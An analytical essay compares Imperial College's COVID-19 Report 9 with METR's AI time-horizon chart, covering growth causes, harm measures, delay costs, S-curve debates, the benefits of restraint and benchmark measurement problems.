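Report 9 and METR's chart both describe fast exponential growth, but Report 9 also explains why infections were rising and where the rise would end, and it estimates the deaths under each policy. METR's chart shows only how quickly the length of tasks that models can do has grown. Other research on AI supplies some of what the chart lacks.

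| What a government needs | Report 9 | Time-horizon chart | Other work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cause of the growth | Infected people infect others | None | Models that link progress to computing power |
| A ceiling | About 81% of the population infected | None | Rough projections of limits on chips and energy |
| A vertical axis that measures harm | Deaths and critical care beds | Hours of skilled human work | Tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons |
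| A threshold | About 5,000 beds | None | Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks |
| Policy options | Five measures, alone and combined | None | Compute models and scenario studies |
| Data that can refute it within weeks | Hospital admissions and deaths | New models every few months | Tests of each new model, which do not check forecasts of harm |

METR estimates each model's time horizon without using its release date, as Fithian points out, so the exponential trend is an observation with no theory behind it. Epidemiologists could derive a growth rate from R and the generation time, and they knew that fewer contacts would lower that growth rate.

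Computing power is the nearest equivalent in AI to contacts between people in an epidemic. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, METR's Joel Becker asks what would happen if growth in computing power slowed around 2028 and AI progress slowed in proportion. If the growth rate halved, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 7.2. Models' time horizon is now 27 hours and must double 2.6 times to reach a working month of 167 hours, which would take about 9 months at the current pace and 19 at half of it. A government could use this kind of calculation to estimate the effect of a limit on chips. But the calculation assumes that AI progress slows in proportion to growth in computing power, whereas the link between contacts and infections was well established.

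AI may also be speeding up its own development, which would be closer to how infections produce more infections. Newsroom America reported that a heavily redacted METR study in November 2026 suggested AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR has also published an eight-parameter forecasting model in which AI does 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. The model forecasts automation but not the damage it might do, which a government would still have to work out.

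The threshold missing from AI trend charts is harder to replace. The red line in Report 9 showed hospital capacity in the same units as the curves, so readers could see by how much demand would exceed supply. Leading AI developers have published safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards once a model has them. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, set one threshold at a model that could help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. That threshold can't be drawn on METR's chart because nobody knows what time horizon it corresponds to. Developers also set their own thresholds and mostly decide for themselves whether a model has crossed them, whereas in March 2020 the warning about capacity came from the people who ran the hospitals.

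Scenario studies do include policies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes one that lists strategies for the United States, from developing safe superintelligence jointly with China to a verified global halt above set thresholds. To match Report 9, such a study would need to estimate the damage under each strategy with a model that others could rerun with different assumptions. It would also have to predict how rival countries would respond, because a country that stops building advanced AI is still exposed to AI built elsewhere. Ferguson's team could mostly ignore other countries' responses, since a lockdown in England reduced infections there whatever France did.

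### What a delay costs

The best argument for the comparison is that delay can do a lot of harm when something grows quickly. If infections double every four days, a week's delay allows 1.75 doublings (7/4), or 3.4 times as many infections. On METR's latest estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time, the same number of doublings takes 6.3 months.

| Delay in March 2020 | Doublings | Equivalent at 3.6 months | Equivalent at 7 months |
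|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.25 | 27 days | 1.8 months |
| One week | 1.75 | 6.3 months | 12 months |
| Ten days, from SAGE's first hospital projections to the NHS's answer | 2.5 | 9 months | 18 months |

A government that waits a week to act on AI therefore loses very little, since time horizons grow by less than 5% in that time. But governments also act much more slowly on AI than they did on COVID-19, so AI may be moving faster than the virus did relative to the likely response. British ministers announced school closures on the day SAGE advised them. The EU's AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption, and at the current pace time horizons would double ten times in that period, a thousandfold increase.

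Acting late may also be harder to make up for with AI. Suppression brought R below 1, so COVID-19 infections fell week after week. Halting AI development would leave existing models as capable as they were, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for download.

The other part of the argument is that people expect growth to be slower than it is. Lammers and colleagues found this for coronavirus cases, and FAI uses the term "exponential blindness" for the same mistake about AI. Experts make the related mistake of expecting growth to level off too soon. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows official forecasts that wrongly predicted, year after year, that the rapid growth of solar power would end. In 2025 a sceptic wrote *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, and in 2026 added that they seemed to have been wrong.

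These examples show that people often underestimate trends that continue, but not that a given trend will continue. Anyone collecting failed forecasts could also find some that failed because the trend stopped. Fox's more useful lesson for policymakers is to watch the slope more than the latest point.

### Why a doubling of task length is not a doubling of harm

If infections double and hospitals can still cope, deaths roughly double too. A doubling on METR's chart has no such fixed effect. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, explains in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that doubling the time horizon does not double how much work AI can take over. An AI that needs half as many human corrections will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each correction will take longer.

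*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an August 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no existing measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of capability. If each hour of task length represented the same amount, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12) would be larger than all earlier progress combined. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score, progress over the same period looks like a nearly straight line.

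How much a doubling of the time horizon matters also depends on the kind of harm. On METR's curve with a typical slope, a model with a time horizon of h hours has an h/(h + 40) chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 40 hours. An attacker may need only one success in many attempts, while a company that wants to replace an employee needs nearly every task to go well.

| Time horizon | One attempt succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds | Five in a row succeed |
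|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 11% | 69% | 0.002% |
| 10 hours | 20% | 89% | 0.03% |
| 20 hours | 33% | 98% | 0.4% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 99.9% | 3% |
| 80 hours | 67% | almost 100% | 13% |
| 160 hours | 80% | almost 100% | 33% |

Most of the danger from the attacker is already present at five hours, and the last three doublings add almost nothing, whereas in the company's case the first three doublings hardly matter and the last two matter a great deal. These figures exaggerate the benefit of retrying because they treat every attempt as independent, while METR found that models fail at some tasks every time. But even a rough calculation shows that the same curve of task lengths can correspond to very different curves of harm.

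Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. On a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. So the chart is a poor guide even to the economic value of models' abilities.

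A chart can still be useful without measuring damage. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whom Fithian cites, compares METR's chart with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The Keeling Curve doesn't measure damage either, but climate scientists can estimate how much warming the carbon dioxide causes and what that warming will do. There is no accepted way to convert task length in hours into deaths, lost jobs or stolen money.

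### Whether the growth will stop

Epidemic growth ends, and critics of METR's chart expect the growth it shows in AI to end too. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls the assumption that such growth will continue indefinitely the "trillion pound baby fallacy", since a baby that doubles its weight in four months will not keep doubling it. Marcus mentions shortages of energy and chips as possible limits, and thinks methods that work for code may fail where answers are harder to check.

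In *AI Is Not Covid*, John Coogan argues that the virus had to run out of people to infect, whereas AI uses so little of the available energy that it could keep growing for a long time. He still expects bottlenecks to spread AI's effects over a series of S-curves, leaving society time to adjust. But the first wave of COVID-19 is a poor example of growth reaching its natural limit, because it ended when people changed their behaviour, long before most of them had caught the virus.

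Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made the most detailed case that progress was about to level off. They fitted an S-curve to METR's task-length estimates for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. The S-curve had a far smaller average squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but Ge and colleagues caution that the comparison is unfair because they minimised errors in task length, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of task length. Errors for early models are tiny in raw minutes, so the S-curve depended almost entirely on the newest models.

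An S-curve of this type reaches half its final height at its inflection point. METR's estimate for GPT-5, released two months later, was then about 2.3 hours, so the ceiling had to be below roughly 4.6 hours. METR raised its GPT-5 estimate to 3.6 hours with its next set of tasks, which would put the ceiling at about 7 hours. FAI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the paper appeared. METR soon estimated one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. That estimate alone was too uncertain to rule out such a ceiling, but by November the best public models had reached 27 hours.

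Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language models and one for training them to reason step by step. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential until the last one flattens, so progress continues only while new breakthroughs arrive. In their fit, reasoning passed its inflection point in June 2026, and the forecast fell below METR's trend after early July. Kinniment and colleagues found no such slowdown in November. The argument that growth needs new breakthroughs could still be right if developers have kept finding them.

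The data available in early 2026 could not have settled the question. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, found that four curves fitted METR's results about equally well. An exponential curve reached month-long tasks in September 2028 on average, an accelerating curve reached them in November 2027, and a curve that levelled off almost never reached them. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once a large share of computing power was going into reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. METR's November figure is still about tenfold a year, so any such slowdown would come later.

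*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that people who do not understand what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. In the essay's version of this rule, a trend that has run for *a* years has a *t*/(*a* + *t*) chance of ending within the next *t* years. Counting from 2019, the rule gives AI progress a 22% chance of ending within two years. The same rule would have failed in March 2020. By the middle of that month the British epidemic had been growing for about ten weeks, so the rule gave a 9% chance that growth would end within a week, but infections peaked roughly a week later. The rule does not account for people deciding to stop a trend, which is the decision a government is trying to make.

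### What restraint would give up

More capable AI has benefits as well as dangers, whereas nobody benefits from catching a virus. Fewer infections were a gain in themselves, and the argument in 2020 was about what people had to give up to reduce them. Chilson and Frazier (2026) raise this difference in *Something big is happening in AI*, objecting to a viral essay in which the entrepreneur Matt Shumer compared the state of AI to February 2020. They write that AI is not "an epidemic that we need to hunker down and wait out", and give examples of what people would lose. Researchers at Dartmouth Health use AI to find urgent cases among thousands of patients' messages, and a Cambridge team has built a device that helps stroke survivors speak.

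Chilson and Frazier are right that the comparison can understate the drawbacks of restraint, though they work at the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, and chose only favourable examples. A six-month pause would delay useful medical tools along with dangerous ones, and the chart doesn't show how to weigh one against the other. Report 9 also left out the drawbacks of its measures, which British ministers were still struggling to weigh months later.

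Their objection is much stronger against a general halt than against narrower rules. Testing a new model for help with biological weapons would not stop a hospital from using AI to sort its messages. In early 2020 governments could not tell who was infected, so they had few targeted tools and restricted almost everyone. Coogan adds that anyone could catch the virus, while AI that is good at writing software affects some jobs long before others. This difference also favours targeted measures over warning the whole population to change how it lives.

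### Counting cases and testing models

In March 2020, increases in virus testing made the British epidemic seem to grow faster than it did. Task suites have nearly the opposite problem, because once a model can do almost everything in a suite, its score cannot rise much further and the estimate of its ability becomes very uncertain. According to Fithian, METR's chart was last updated in May 2026, and new results came only in November. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that gap spanned about as many doublings as a week without data in March 2020.

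Replacing the tasks creates a problem similar to the one with testing, because the new points come from a different sample. METR checked for this in January 2026 by combining new estimates for recent models with old estimates for the earliest ones. The doubling time for 2019 to 2025 was 196 days either way, so the long-run trend did not depend on the change of tasks. The size of the recent acceleration is less certain. METR had no valid human time for 29% of its tasks, including most of the longest, and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler notes that the doubling time itself could be wrong if the people METR timed on harder tasks were also more skilled.

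Calculation errors matter too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that until early March 2026, METR's program included an unintended penalty term when fitting each model's success curve. Outside analysts can find such mistakes because METR publishes much of its data, whereas Imperial had not published CovidSim's code when Report 9 came out.

The choice of what to test can also produce a misleading pattern, and charts that agree may share the same bias. In February 2020 nearly all of the UK's confirmed cases had links to travel, largely because few people except travellers and their contacts could get a test. A computer can score all of METR's original tasks, which is also why developers train their models on similar ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics,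 and warns that work whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

Britain eventually solved its version of this problem by testing a random sample of the population. AI researchers cannot copy that solution directly, because there is no agreed list of the world's tasks to sample from. Kwa acknowledges that METR never precisely defined the range of tasks its suite represents, and that other reasonable ranges could give quite different trends.

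Virus testing also became easier as laboratories expanded, while measuring AI becomes harder as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. If task lengths have to grow tenfold a year to keep up with the models, the hours needed to time people on them will also grow tenfold. A person working full time would need 3.6 months to finish a task of about 620 hours, and the models' time horizon would double in that time. On the current trend, public models will reach a 620-hour time horizon in the spring of 2028.
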